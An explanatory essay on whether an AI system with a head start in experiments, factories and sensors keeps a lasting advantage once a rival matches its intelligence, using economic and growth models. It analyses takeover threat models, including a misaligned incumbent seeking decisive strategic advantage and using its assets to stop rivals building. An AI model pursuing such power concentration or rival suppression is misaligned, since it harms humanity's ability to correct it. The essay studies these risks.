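# Accumulated physical experiments and infrastructure as lasting incumbent advantages

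## What an incumbent still holds when a rival becomes as intelligent

An AI system that becomes highly intelligent before its rivals could use the extra time to run physical experiments, build factories and power stations, and install sensors that record what happens in the world. If a second system later becomes just as intelligent, the first still has all of this. How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast the second system can acquire the same things. That requires physical work, and good planning can reduce the time it takes but perhaps not eliminate it.

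Suppose one AI system has had a two-year head start in laboratories, factories and sensors. The incumbent is this system together with whatever people or organisation it serves. The follower is a second system that has just reached intelligence parity, meaning it now reasons, plans and designs as well as the incumbent. It has computers, money and access to ordinary suppliers, but almost no physical assets of its own. Two years is a plausible gap. Katja Grace (2014) reports in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the fifth chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that in some of Bostrom's historical examples the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

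Whether a later system can catch up matters most if the incumbent is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers never intended. A better-aligned successor could still check or displace the incumbent if catching up takes only a year or two, but if no later system can catch up, the first mistake may be permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists AI takeover and the concentration of power among the great challenges of that period, and some opportunities to address such challenges may pass before an aligned superintelligence exists to help.

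Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. An actor that used it could form a singleton, his term for a single agency able to solve every major problem of global coordination. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, adopts Bostrom's definition and considers whether a country could gain this advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In Bostrom's chapter, the advantage comes mainly from a gap in capability between AI projects, which a fast takeoff widens. The two-year case assumes the gap in intelligence has closed, so any remaining advantage has to come from the incumbent's physical assets and what it learned from them.

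### Three kinds of asset

The first kind is experimental results. Suppose the incumbent has finished 24,000 experiments and learned which alloys crack, which catalysts foul and which drug candidates poison the liver. These results are data, so a follower with access could copy them in minutes. It might also buy or steal them. If the incumbent guards them well, the follower can still repeat the experiments and get the same results. It can also learn a good deal from the incumbent's products. Taking apart a battery sold on the open market reveals much of its chemistry, but little about the hundreds of recipes that failed.

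A rival that copies a factory's design still has to build the factory. It can buy machines if someone will sell them, and some are already cheap. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a price of around $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid robot from the Chinese firm Unitree. But Binder also expects that once AI can do human cognitive work, investors will bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and the machine tools needed to make more robots will be in short supply. A late buyer with plenty of money might still have to wait for equipment.

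Physical plant is also the asset most worth seizing. A government can nationalise in a day a factory that took two years to build. In the discussion below Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to lose its productive assets to force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. A rival that can neither buy nor seize plant can still build its own, and how far behind that leaves it depends on how long construction takes.

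A follower can buy or build its own sensors, and it can copy or buy the incumbent's sensor records if the incumbent allows it. But if only the incumbent's sensors recorded two years of groundwater levels under a mining region, and the incumbent keeps the file to itself, no later instrument can observe those two years. This kind of strict permanence exists only for unrepeatable observations that nobody else made. It may not be worth much, since two fresh years of data may serve the follower just as well for most purposes.

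### Why a follower cannot simply hurry

Each of these assets is a stock, meaning that it has accumulated over time. The 24,000 finished experiments, for example, are a stock to which the incumbent adds a flow of 1,000 each month. Parity lets the follower direct its own flow as well as the incumbent does, but it does not change the stocks.

A rich follower might try to catch up by running many experiments at once, which works when the experiments don't depend on each other. A thousand furnaces can test a thousand alloys in the time one furnace takes to test one. But if each month's alloy depends on how the last one failed, 24 rounds take 24 months, and the other 999 furnaces stand idle or test guesses. The serial depth of the work is the number of steps that have to be done one after another.

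Each step also has a time floor, the shortest time in which anyone can complete it with a given technology, however much they spend. Testing whether a coating survives six months in seawater takes six months, unless someone finds a quicker test that predicts the same thing. If the steps must be done one after another, the whole programme takes at least the sum of their floors. A follower can catch up faster by needing fewer steps or by making the steps shorter. People disagree about how many steps good reasoning can replace. Even above the floor, working faster tends to cost more for the same result or produce less for the same spending, an effect economists call time compression diseconomies.

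The assumption under examination is that intelligence and money can speed up experiments and construction only so far. Current timelines give it some initial support. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading AI model at about three months. Getting new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip plant takes years. Forethought adds that these lags might shorten as AI advances technology, so they describe current practice, not minimum times.

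*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the idea of a floor with a simulated "oracle", an agent with perfect judgement about what to try next. Even the oracle needed 902 units of time to make every available gain in capability in a physical domain, against 9.4 in a digital one. That is about 95 times as long, close to the hundredfold difference in waiting time per test. But the waiting time is an assumption of the simulation, so the result shows what follows if physical tests are slow, not how slow they must be.

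An incumbent with a two-year start may have a lead of less than two years. It may have been less intelligent than it is now for much of that time, and some of its 24 rounds were probably dead ends. A follower that starts out as intelligent as the incumbent is now might choose better from the beginning. If it needs only 15 rounds of a month each, it reaches the incumbent's present position in 15 months.

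### Time leads and ratio leads

An incumbent's lead can be measured as a time or a ratio. The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the incumbent's current position. The ratio lead is the incumbent's stock divided by the follower's at the same moment. The two can change quite differently.

In the first example, both sides add 12,000 experiments a year after reaching parity in intelligence, with no shortcuts. In the second, factories build more factories and double in number every year, and the incumbent has four at parity while the follower has one.

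| Years after parity | Experiments, incumbent and follower | Ratio | Factories, incumbent and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 and 12,000 | 3.0 | 8 and 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 48,000 and 24,000 | 2.0 | 16 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 72,000 and 48,000 | 1.5 | 64 and 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 144,000 and 120,000 | 1.2 | 4,096 and 1,024 | 4 |

The incumbent is two years ahead in every row, for both assets. Its stock of experiments falls from three times the rival's total to 1.2 times, while the ratio for factories stays constant. Forethought makes the same point about national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times as large. If larger economies also grow faster, the ratio widens.

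Binder applies the factory arithmetic to states, where the incumbent's proportional lead depends a good deal on when it gets its head start. From American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, so a two-year head start would give the incumbent four times its rival's output. During the early build-out, before the economy is fully automated, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double. At that pace, the same head start would give the incumbent only about 1.4 times its rival's capacity.

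Which lead matters depends on the contest. The ratio matters in a war of production, where one side may have four times as many drones, and the time lead matters in a race to build a new weapon first. Sometimes neither matters for long. If 30,000 experiments are enough to design a reliable reactor, the follower in the table has its design two and a half years after parity, and the incumbent's thousands of further experiments add little.

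A lead of a given length is also worth more when technology advances faster. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would match those 30 years, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months would. Kokotajlo offered this as an argument by analogy and disclaimed any expertise in history. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, similarly suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. When output doubles about every 30 years, as it has in recent history, having twice a rival's output corresponds to a 30-year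 lead. If output doubled every year, the same ratio would correspond to a one-year lead.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds it possible that, when AI progress speeds up further AI progress, companies with only slightly different technical skill end up far apart in effective capability and power. An incumbent could have used such a period to build infrastructure.

### What wears a lead down

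Erosion is the loss of a stock's value through wear, ageing or obsolescence. The side with the larger stock loses more to it. Suppose each side builds ten factories a year and a fifth of all factories wear out annually. Neither side can then grow beyond 50 factories, because at that size losses equal additions. If the incumbent has 20 factories at parity and the follower has none, ten years later they have about 47 and 45. Without wear, they would have 120 and 100. Erosion is also a strong drag on real economies. Binder notes that most reinvestment today goes to replacing worn-out capital.

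Physical assets can become obsolete before they wear out. Kokotajlo gives the example of the best fleets of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860. A follower that builds only the newer type avoids spending money on the older one. For digital assets, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a leading AI firm that stops all research while its competitors continue. The firm's effective capital decays at about 23 percent a year, which would halve it in three years. Steelworks presumably last longer than software, and an incumbent has no reason to stop investing, so the simulation is relevant to how much a firm loses by standing still rather than to what would happen in the two-year case.

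Diffusion is the spread of the knowledge in the incumbent's assets through publication, trade, observation, reverse engineering or theft. Christiano argued in a passage written for Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition, because a small group gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which is a much larger advantage than a fourfold lead in factories over one follower.

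Forethought likewise thinks it unrealistic to stop a rival country from obtaining a few chips or robots to take apart, and expects that only a large, coordinated effort could hold diffusion back. Kokotajlo gives leaks less weight, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to make its own. They disagree less than it seems, since a rival can learn how to build a plant long before it has built one.

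In the very long run, there may be a limit to what an incumbent can discover. Bostrom uses "technological maturity" to mean the state in which an actor has attained nearly every capability that physics allows. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* sets out his related hypothesis that civilisation will eventually obtain all possible technological capabilities if development efforts do not cease. If both systems keep developing, the incumbent eventually runs out of things to discover and the follower catches up, which ends the incumbent's lead in knowledge.

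An incumbent's lead in quantity may last even after technology matures. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, which would take some 17 years at one doubling a year. If the incumbent kept its fourfold lead throughout, and the two systems were then using all of a shared energy supply, the incumbent would be using four-fifths of it. Mature technology would not by itself make the incumbent give up its larger share. So a limit helps a follower catch up when each side can reach it separately, as with the best possible battery, but may preserve the incumbent's lead when the two sides share it, as with land or sunlight.

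An incumbent might also use its assets to stop the follower from building at all. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, treats this as the natural first expectation for a power-seeking system with enough power. This would be a separate reason for the incumbent's advantage to last, because it would hold back a rival even if experiments and factories were quick to reproduce.

No AI system with two years of such assets has yet faced an equally intelligent rival, so all the evidence is indirect. Humans also set the pace in most of it, so it is a better guide to how long physical work has taken than to how long it must take. Economists have a theory of assets that firms cannot accumulate quickly, and growth models of a leader and a follower. Other researchers have modelled or argued about how far intelligence can replace tests, and laboratories have measured how much testing they could save or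 shorten. The remaining evidence comes from industrial construction and production records, observations from deployed sensor networks, and historical cases of rivals who knew the science but lacked the plant or the data.

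## Economic theory of assets that take time to accumulate

Some firms stay ahead for many years, even though their rivals can usually see their success and would gladly pay for whatever produces it. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, traced this to assets that firms cannot buy. A company has to build a reputation for quality or the loyalty of its dealers by behaving consistently over a long period.

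"Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage" (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) compares an asset that takes time to accumulate to the water in a bathtub. Spending is the water coming in from the tap, and depreciation is a leak. The owner can increase spending immediately, but the asset still takes time to build up.

Dierickx and Cool's argument applies to only part of an AI incumbent's position. They hold that freely tradeable assets give no lasting advantage, and furnaces, pumps and standard sensors can be bought on the market. Their argument applies better to a plant tuned to its own materials, or to test results that the incumbent refuses to sell. The test results are still an imperfect fit because, unlike a reputation, they could be transferred if the incumbent chose to do so.

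Dierickx and Cool were criticising Jay Barney's 1986 argument that firms buy the assets they need in competitive markets for roughly what they are worth, so only better information or luck produces unusual profits. Barney replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* that building a stock of assets also has a cost, and that the same model can compare this cost with the value of using the stock. The dispute is fairly narrow, because Dierickx and Cool accepted that firms compete to accumulate assets much as they compete to buy them, and their theory explains how long an advantage lasts, not how to gain one. Once an AI incumbent has a lead, the important question is how long it will last. Barney's point still applies to the follower, which has to decide whether catching up is worth the cost.

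### Five properties that slow down copying

Dierickx and Cool name five properties that can make a stock hard to copy. One is time compression diseconomies, which means that the same total effort builds less of the stock when it is squeezed into a shorter time. They introduce the idea with a joke about a British lord's lawn, which an American visitor could easily copy except for the five centuries of upkeep. They also give the examples of a business student, who learns less in one year than in two even with twice the teaching, and a research programme, which yields less know-how if the firm doubles the spending and halves the time.

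Some of this penalty comes from the learner's limits. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, and that the penalty was worse at clinics treating mainly complex cases. A system that can study every case record overnight might avoid much of this. But some of the penalty comes from the material, and a follower as intelligent as the incumbent still has to wait for concrete to cure. Similarly, a follower with enough money could install 10,000 sensors in a month, but it would still have to wait through two winters to collect two winters of data.

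A large stock can also make further additions easier, an effect Dierickx and Cool call asset mass efficiencies. A laboratory with 24,000 results can choose its next experiment better than one with 50. A plant that makes its own machine tools can expand without waiting for suppliers, and a new sensor is easier to calibrate when there are others nearby. Parity in reasoning ability weakens this advantage only a little, because the follower still has less data to reason from, though general scientific knowledge can fill some of the gap.

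Such efficiencies hurt a follower most when the stock needs a critical mass. Dierickx and Cool's example is a dealer network in a new region, where the hardest part is getting a foothold. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) models this mathematically for the capabilities of national economies. In the model, a capability erodes over time but grows faster where more of it already exists. If growth depends only weakly on the existing stock, any economy that has a little of the capability builds up toward a steady level. If the dependence is strong, the capability can have a threshold below which it decays to nothing. A follower facing such a threshold would gain nothing from slow, steady investment and would have to invest enough at once to cross it.

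Growth in one stock can also depend on another stock, which Dierickx and Cool call interconnectedness. Their example is a manufacturer whose new products begin as customers' requests. A rival without a service network to gather such requests has trouble developing the technology. An AI follower could meet the same difficulty in several places. Its laboratory needs a plant to make specimens at full scale, and the plant needs sensors to find out why batches fail. The follower can plan what to build first and rent some of the missing pieces, but it still lacks the rest even if its AI matches the incumbent's.

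Machines wear out, sensors drift and findings go out of date, and this erosion usually narrows a lead. But Dierickx and Cool add that a leader can hold its position despite rapid decay if its size makes maintenance cheaper. They also connect how slowly an asset erodes to how well it deters rivals. A firm can reverse a decision about prices or output as soon as a rival appears, but a factory it has already built is still there, so the rival has to expect the firm to use it. Durable plant might therefore discourage a follower from starting.

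Parity should weaken causal ambiguity more than any other property. A stock is causally ambiguous when outsiders, and sometimes even its owner, cannot say exactly which actions produced it. Suppose the incumbent's battery line works well because its building happens to be dry, and nobody has noticed. Human imitators might copy the machines and fail for years. A follower that can model the chemistry and compare thousands of possible explanations should find the cause sooner, though it may still need a few test batches to confirm it.

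Dierickx and Cool include luck under the same heading. They compare pharmaceutical firms to gamblers at different slot machines, where each firm's existing asset stocks set the odds of its machine. Parity helps the follower choose a better machine, and the incumbent's products help by showing which machines paid out. But if the incumbent won with a compound whose structure it keeps secret, the follower may have to play many rounds.

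A rival can sometimes substitute for an incumbent's asset instead of copying it. Xerox dominated the market for small and medium copiers partly through its large network of service engineers. Canon, which had no such network, used its research to design copiers that needed much less service, and this made part of Xerox's network obsolete. Parity probably makes such substitution more likely, since substitution depends on design. A follower without the incumbent's steelworks might design a machine that uses little steel, though it would still have to build and test the machine.

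### How fast erosion closes a gap

The bathtub has a simple equation. If S is the stock, I the amount added per year and d the fraction that erodes per year, then

dS/dt = I − d·S

The stock rises until erosion equals investment, at S = I/d. If the incumbent and the follower invest the same constant amount, subtracting one equation from the other removes I, so the gap between their stocks shrinks as exp(−dt) and halves every 0.693/d years. The last column of the table applies to the case where the incumbent started from nothing two years before parity, and the follower starts from nothing at parity and invests twice as much per year.

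| Erosion per year | Gap halves in | Share of gap left after 10 years | Follower investing double draws level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.7 years | 82% | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 37% | 1.7 years |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 5% | 1.2 years |

With equal investment, the follower stays two years behind at every erosion rate because it follows the same path as the incumbent, starting two years later. Growth slows as the stock nears its ceiling, so the two-year lag eventually leaves only a very small gap in stock. A follower that can invest twice as much catches up within two years in every row. If money turned into assets this smoothly, the incumbent's lead would last only as long as its rival was poorer or less willing to spend.

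Published erosion rates vary widely. Statistics Canada lists rates of 2 and 6 percent a year for electric power structures from two national sources, or half-lives of about 35 and 12 years. Its *Depreciation rates for select machinery and equipment categories* reports that computers lost about 43 percent of their value a year between 1985 and 2010, a half-life of 1.6 years. These rates measure loss of monetary value, and an old power line may carry as much current as a new one. Still, it seems safe to say that a lead in power stations would last much longer than a lead in computers.

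The depreciation rate for knowledge is much less certain. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, estimated it for American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003 and found a rate near zero using firms' output, but 20 to 40 percent using their stock market value. This may be because a finding can remain useful in production long after competitors have copied it and removed its commercial value. If so, the low rate is the better guide to what an AI incumbent could still do with its experiments, and the high rate to what it could charge for them. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* finds that rates in American high-technology industries are generally above the 15 percent that economists used to assume.

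*On the Strategic Accumulation of Intangible Assets* tested the accumulation argument on pharmaceutical firms and found evidence against it. The firms' intangible stocks approached a steady level rather quickly, so an entrant could catch up with an incumbent by matching its investment until both stocks levelled off. The need to accumulate did not by itself keep rivals out. In the equation, a stock reaches 90 percent of its ceiling in 7.7 years if it erodes at 30 percent a year, and in 115 years if it erodes at 2 percent. The pharmaceutical result is consistent with fast erosion and may not apply to dams or power lines.

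The equation simplifies by assuming equal investment and constant erosion. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, modelled a race in which past research counts toward success, unlike earlier models in which a firm's accumulated knowledge did not affect its behaviour. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up, which would close the gap faster than the equation predicts. In the simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, the erosion rate rises as a firm falls further behind its competitors. If a follower's assets lost value in this way, the gap would close more slowly. The equation also does not cover factories that build more factories, which belong to growth models.

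Dierickx and Cool argue that rapid erosion together with time compression diseconomies makes a gap in assets extremely hard to sustain. The extra cost of building quickly falls on the incumbent as well as the follower, because the incumbent must keep replacing assets that wear out. At 30 percent annual erosion, an owner of 100 plants must replace 30 a year to maintain that number, and an owner of 50 must replace 15. If cost rises with the square of the building rate, the larger owner pays four times as much to keep twice as many plants.

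### What speed costs

The stock equation has no penalty for haste, because a million dollars adds the same amount whether the follower spends it in a day or a year. Gonçalo Pacheco-de-Almeida and Peter Zemsky's 2007 paper, *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, derives the cost of speed from diminishing returns to effort. Suppose progress per month is proportional to the square root of spending per month. To finish in half the time, a firm must progress twice as fast, so it must spend four times as much each month. It spends this amount for half as many months, so the total cost doubles.

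Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, in *Some Like It Free*, a later paper, give the formula for this square-root case when the firm also discounts future costs:

C(T) = rZ² / (e^(rT) − 1)

Here T is the development time, r the discount rate and Z the amount of progress the project requires. At a 10 percent discount rate, cutting a project from four years to two multiplies its cost by about 2.2. The real penalty for speed may be steeper. They cite Intel's 386 processor, which took 48 months and $200 million to develop, and an estimate that finishing two weeks sooner would have added $8.6 million to the cost. That is about 4 percent more money for 1 percent less time, nearly four times the increase the formula gives.

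The progress a firm needs to make, Z, starts at the complexity of the technology. The firm's own capability (intelligence) and any knowledge that leaks from the leader (diffusion) each reduce Z by some proportion. Because cost depends on the square of Z, a follower that needs half as much progress can meet the same deadline for a quarter of the money.

Imitation pays if some development time leaves the follower with a profit. Let Δ be the extra income per year from having the technology. Delay makes development cheaper but postpones the income, and the best compromise satisfies

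1 − e^(−rT) = rZ/√Δ

If rZ is at least as large as √Δ, imitation isn't worthwhile for any finite T, so the leader keeps its advantage permanently even though nothing physical prevents imitation. In the curves that Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky plot, the discount rate r is 10 percent, Z is 9.5 and Δ is 1.1. With these values, a follower that learns nothing from the leader takes about 24 years to imitate it, and one that learns half of what the leader knows takes six. If Z were 10.5, the follower would never imitate the leader without such learning.

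These long delays depend on the follower caring only about profit. An AI system, or a government behind it, might value catching up far more because it fears what the incumbent will do. If Δ were 100 times as large, the 24-year delay would fall to a little under one year, and the follower would pay nearly 100 times as much to develop the technology. So a frightened rival with a large budget may be able to overcome a lead that looks secure in a commercial market.

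Even with a long lead, a leader can earn less than its follower, because the leader pays for the original development and a follower that waits can use whatever knowledge leaks out. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky find that when the follower waits and imitates, a leader at least as capable as the follower earns more than the follower only if the leaks are small enough. The leader may even gain by leaking on purpose. Intel shared its chip designs with its competitor AMD for a time, and AMD waited and imitated them. When Intel stopped sharing, AMD began developing its own chips in parallel, which hurt Intel's profits. An AI incumbent could use the same tactic, releasing enough old results to persuade a follower to wait for more instead of building its own laboratories.

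### What money cannot buy below a time floor

The cost formula puts a finite price on every development time above zero. A minimum development time makes the shortest times impossible at any price. Suppose the incumbent has 20 plants when the follower begins to match its spending, both sides then pay for ten new plants a year, a tenth of all plants wear out annually, and nobody can build a plant in less than two years. The incumbent keeps opening ten plants a year because its projects are already under way, while the follower opens none until the end of the second year.

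By then the gap has grown from 20 plants to between 34 and 35, whereas without the floor it would have fallen to about 16. The gap then shrinks at the usual rate, but doesn't return to 20 until about seven and a half years after parity.

With extra spending, the follower could still catch up by starting 35 plants on the first day, if enough sites, machines and builders are available, and drawing level when they all open two years later. But no amount of spending would open a plant within 18 months, so the follower would have none in a contest that ended by then. The wait is longer if each generation of plant can be designed only after the previous one has run. In that case, the third generation could not open in less than six years. Better methods or designs could shorten the wait even where money cannot, but if the two sides are equally capable, the incumbent is just as able to find them.

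Economic theory does not specify the minimum time an AI system's assets take to accumulate, how many steps must happen in sequence, or how quickly the assets erode. Dierickx and Cool noted that many accumulation processes lack the properties they describe. Time compression diseconomies may also be less common than the theory suggests. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) found them in only 12 percent of 459 oil and gas projects.

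## Growth models of a leader and a follower

The stock equation suits assets that an owner buys with outside money. Factories that build more factories grow from their own output, so the effect of a two-year lead depends on how the growth rate changes as the stock gets larger. Suppose again that the incumbent has four factories at parity and the follower has one, and the follower needs two years to reach four.

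Under exponential growth, the stock doubles in a fixed time whatever its size. The one-year doubling time used here comes from Binder, and *The industrial explosion* gives about the same figure for robot factories built with current technology.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the stock, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Tom Davidson used this law in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world:

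Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is the starting stock, t is the time since the start, and k is a constant that determines how fast the stock grows. If k is 0.375, a follower with one factory has two after 16 months and four after 24. An incumbent with four factories grows four times as fast in percentage terms and doubles in four months.

Growth towards a ceiling is nearly exponential at first and slows as the stock nears the ceiling. In the table, each side has its own ceiling of 100 factories, and its growth rate is 0.71 × (1 − Y/100) a year, where Y is its number of factories. The follower again goes from one factory to four in two years.

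| Growth law | Time after parity | Incumbent | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 years | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential | 6 years | 256 | 64 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic | 4 months | 8 | 1.14 | 7 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 months | 16 | 1.23 | 13 |
| Hyperbolic | 7 months | 32 | 1.28 | 25 |
| Ceiling of 100 each | 2 years | 14.7 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Ceiling of 100 each | 6 years | 74.5 | 41.5 | 1.8 |
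| Ceiling of 100 each | 10 years | 98.0 | 92.3 | 1.06 |

The follower stays two years behind the leader under all three laws, but the ratio between them depends on the law. The hyperbolic formula gives the incumbent infinitely many factories eight months after parity, so it can describe growth only for a limited period. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder discusses thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth. But even a short period of hyperbolic growth could turn a fourfold lead into a 25-fold one before any such limit applied.

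A time lead stays fixed only while each side grows from its own stock. Kokotajlo later acknowledged in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage) that the original 2019 argument overlooked this. The review compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If a wind blowing on both cars provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

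The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. Suppose the incumbent holds 300 unpublished findings. That is a three-year lead over a follower that gains 100 findings a year, but a lead of less than four months over one that gains 1,000. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leading project makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead through fast growth would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company starting with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

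This correction matters more for an incumbent's knowledge than for its factories, because a published alloy recipe helps both the leader and the follower, while a new steelworks adds only to its owner's capacity.

### Whether the larger side outgrows everyone else

Davidson bases the case for hyperbolic growth on a feedback loop. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, an economy can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output. Factories that copy themselves without improving would grow exponentially. If a larger economy also improves its technology faster, its doubling time keeps falling, and the biggest economy eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly, and presents the argument as tentative.

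When countries trade with each other, their growth depends on their combined stock rather than on each country's own. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If growth depends on size and all the other countries trade among themselves, they form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

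By the same reasoning, comparing four factories with one seems incomplete, because a follower with one factory can trade with thousands it doesn't own. If the incumbent hoards its technology and stays out of that trade, the follower may belong to the larger and faster-growing economy.

Davidson also considers the objection that no country can make everything it needs. Chipmaking, for example, depends on specialised firms in several countries, such as ASML, the Dutch supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, about seven weeks. A leader that grows fast enough could therefore stop trading and accept the loss, or threaten to do so in negotiations. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

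The example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion, but an AI incumbent that makes its own robots and buys its chips might lose much more than a follower with ordinary suppliers.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. Davidson also expects AI companies to sell their services abroad because most of the world's factories and manual workers are there. An American AI might direct German workers in a German factory to build the first generation of advanced robots. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany too, so the new industrial capacity would start and keep growing outside the leading country.

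This helps a follower less if the incumbent owns the foreign plant or forbids its AI to help with copying, and Davidson leaves both possibilities open. Such restrictions would be hard to maintain if several AI companies were competing, but easier for an incumbent with no domestic rivals, because it could refuse any sale that helped a competitor.

A single company would start from a much smaller base. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company acquired $1 trillion of it and everyone else's stock stayed constant, the company would need almost nine doublings to match the rest of the world. That would take about nine months if its capital doubled monthly, but nearly nine years if it doubled annually. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AI reaches human level, but later judged it more plausible if AI software first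 improves very rapidly. With annual doubling, a two-year head start would turn $1 trillion into only $4 trillion, or about 1 percent of the world's stock.

### Whether copying keeps pace with invention

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion because engineers and spies work at human speed. If the leader progresses at 100 times the normal pace, it makes a century's worth of normal progress in the year a rival takes to dissect and reproduce a new machine. Kokotajlo also expected spying to become less useful, because AI systems would replace the employees who might leak secrets.

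Davidson answered that whatever speeds up invention should speed up copying too. He argued that products would reach foreign buyers sooner in a faster economy, and that an engineer who can examine a finished machine has more clues than its inventor had. Kokotajlo had been imagining human engineers trying to copy the work of a superintelligence. He agreed that diffusion might speed up by almost as much as invention if the copying countries had comparable AI of their own.

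Kokotajlo and Davidson largely agree about what happens at intelligence parity, but they disagree about what happens before it. Kokotajlo thought an AI project six months ahead could control more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time its rivals caught up in intelligence, and could then outgrow them. Davidson thought the industrial build-out might take many years after the fastest software progress had ended, which would give rivals time to catch up.

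Much of this depends on how quickly physical capital doubles. A project that starts with 5 percent of the world's capital must multiply it 19-fold to match everyone else's, which means doubling it about every six weeks to get there in six months. If its capital doubles only once a year, it will have about 7 percent of the total after six months. Davidson doubted that anyone could know whether doubling times would fall below three months so soon. Existing firms might also slow the leader down. A firm with machines that nobody else can make could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the follower.

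### A model with three gaps

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put many of these effects into one model. It follows a leader and a follower through three gaps. The technology gap, x, measures how productive each side's methods and AI systems are. The deployment gap, z, measures how widely each side puts AI to work, and the hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and energy. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.69 a twofold lead and 1.39 a fourfold lead. With simplified symbols, the equations are:

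dx/dt = φ + a·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + b·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + c·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's temporary head start, and y is the income gap. The minimum in the technology equation means a side learns only from AI it has enough hardware to run. The maximum in the deployment equation slows the leader when it wants to use more AI than its hardware supports.

| Coefficient | What it controls | Range per year |
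|---|---|---|
| a | Whether a technology gap shrinks or feeds itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| b | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| c | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

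After the head start has ended, and if the leader doesn't reinvest its extra income, the hardware equation becomes dh/dt = c·h. As with erosion in the stock equation, the gap h then halves every 0.693/|c| years, or every 1.9 to 6.9 years for Sytsma's range. Because h is a logarithm, a fourfold lead becomes twofold after one half-life and about 1.4-fold after two.

This differs from exponential growth, where the ratio never falls. Sytsma chose only negative values of c, drawing on construction times for chip plants and data centres, so the model assumes that a hardware lead tends to fade. But with the slowest decay (c = −0.10), the strongest reinvestment (μ = 0.1) and equal technology on both sides, reinvesting the leader's extra income can add to its hardware lead as fast as the lead decays, which keeps the ratio constant.

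Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain coefficient independently and uniformly from its range. Each run covered 20 years, with a head start that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Capital moved to the more productive side quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

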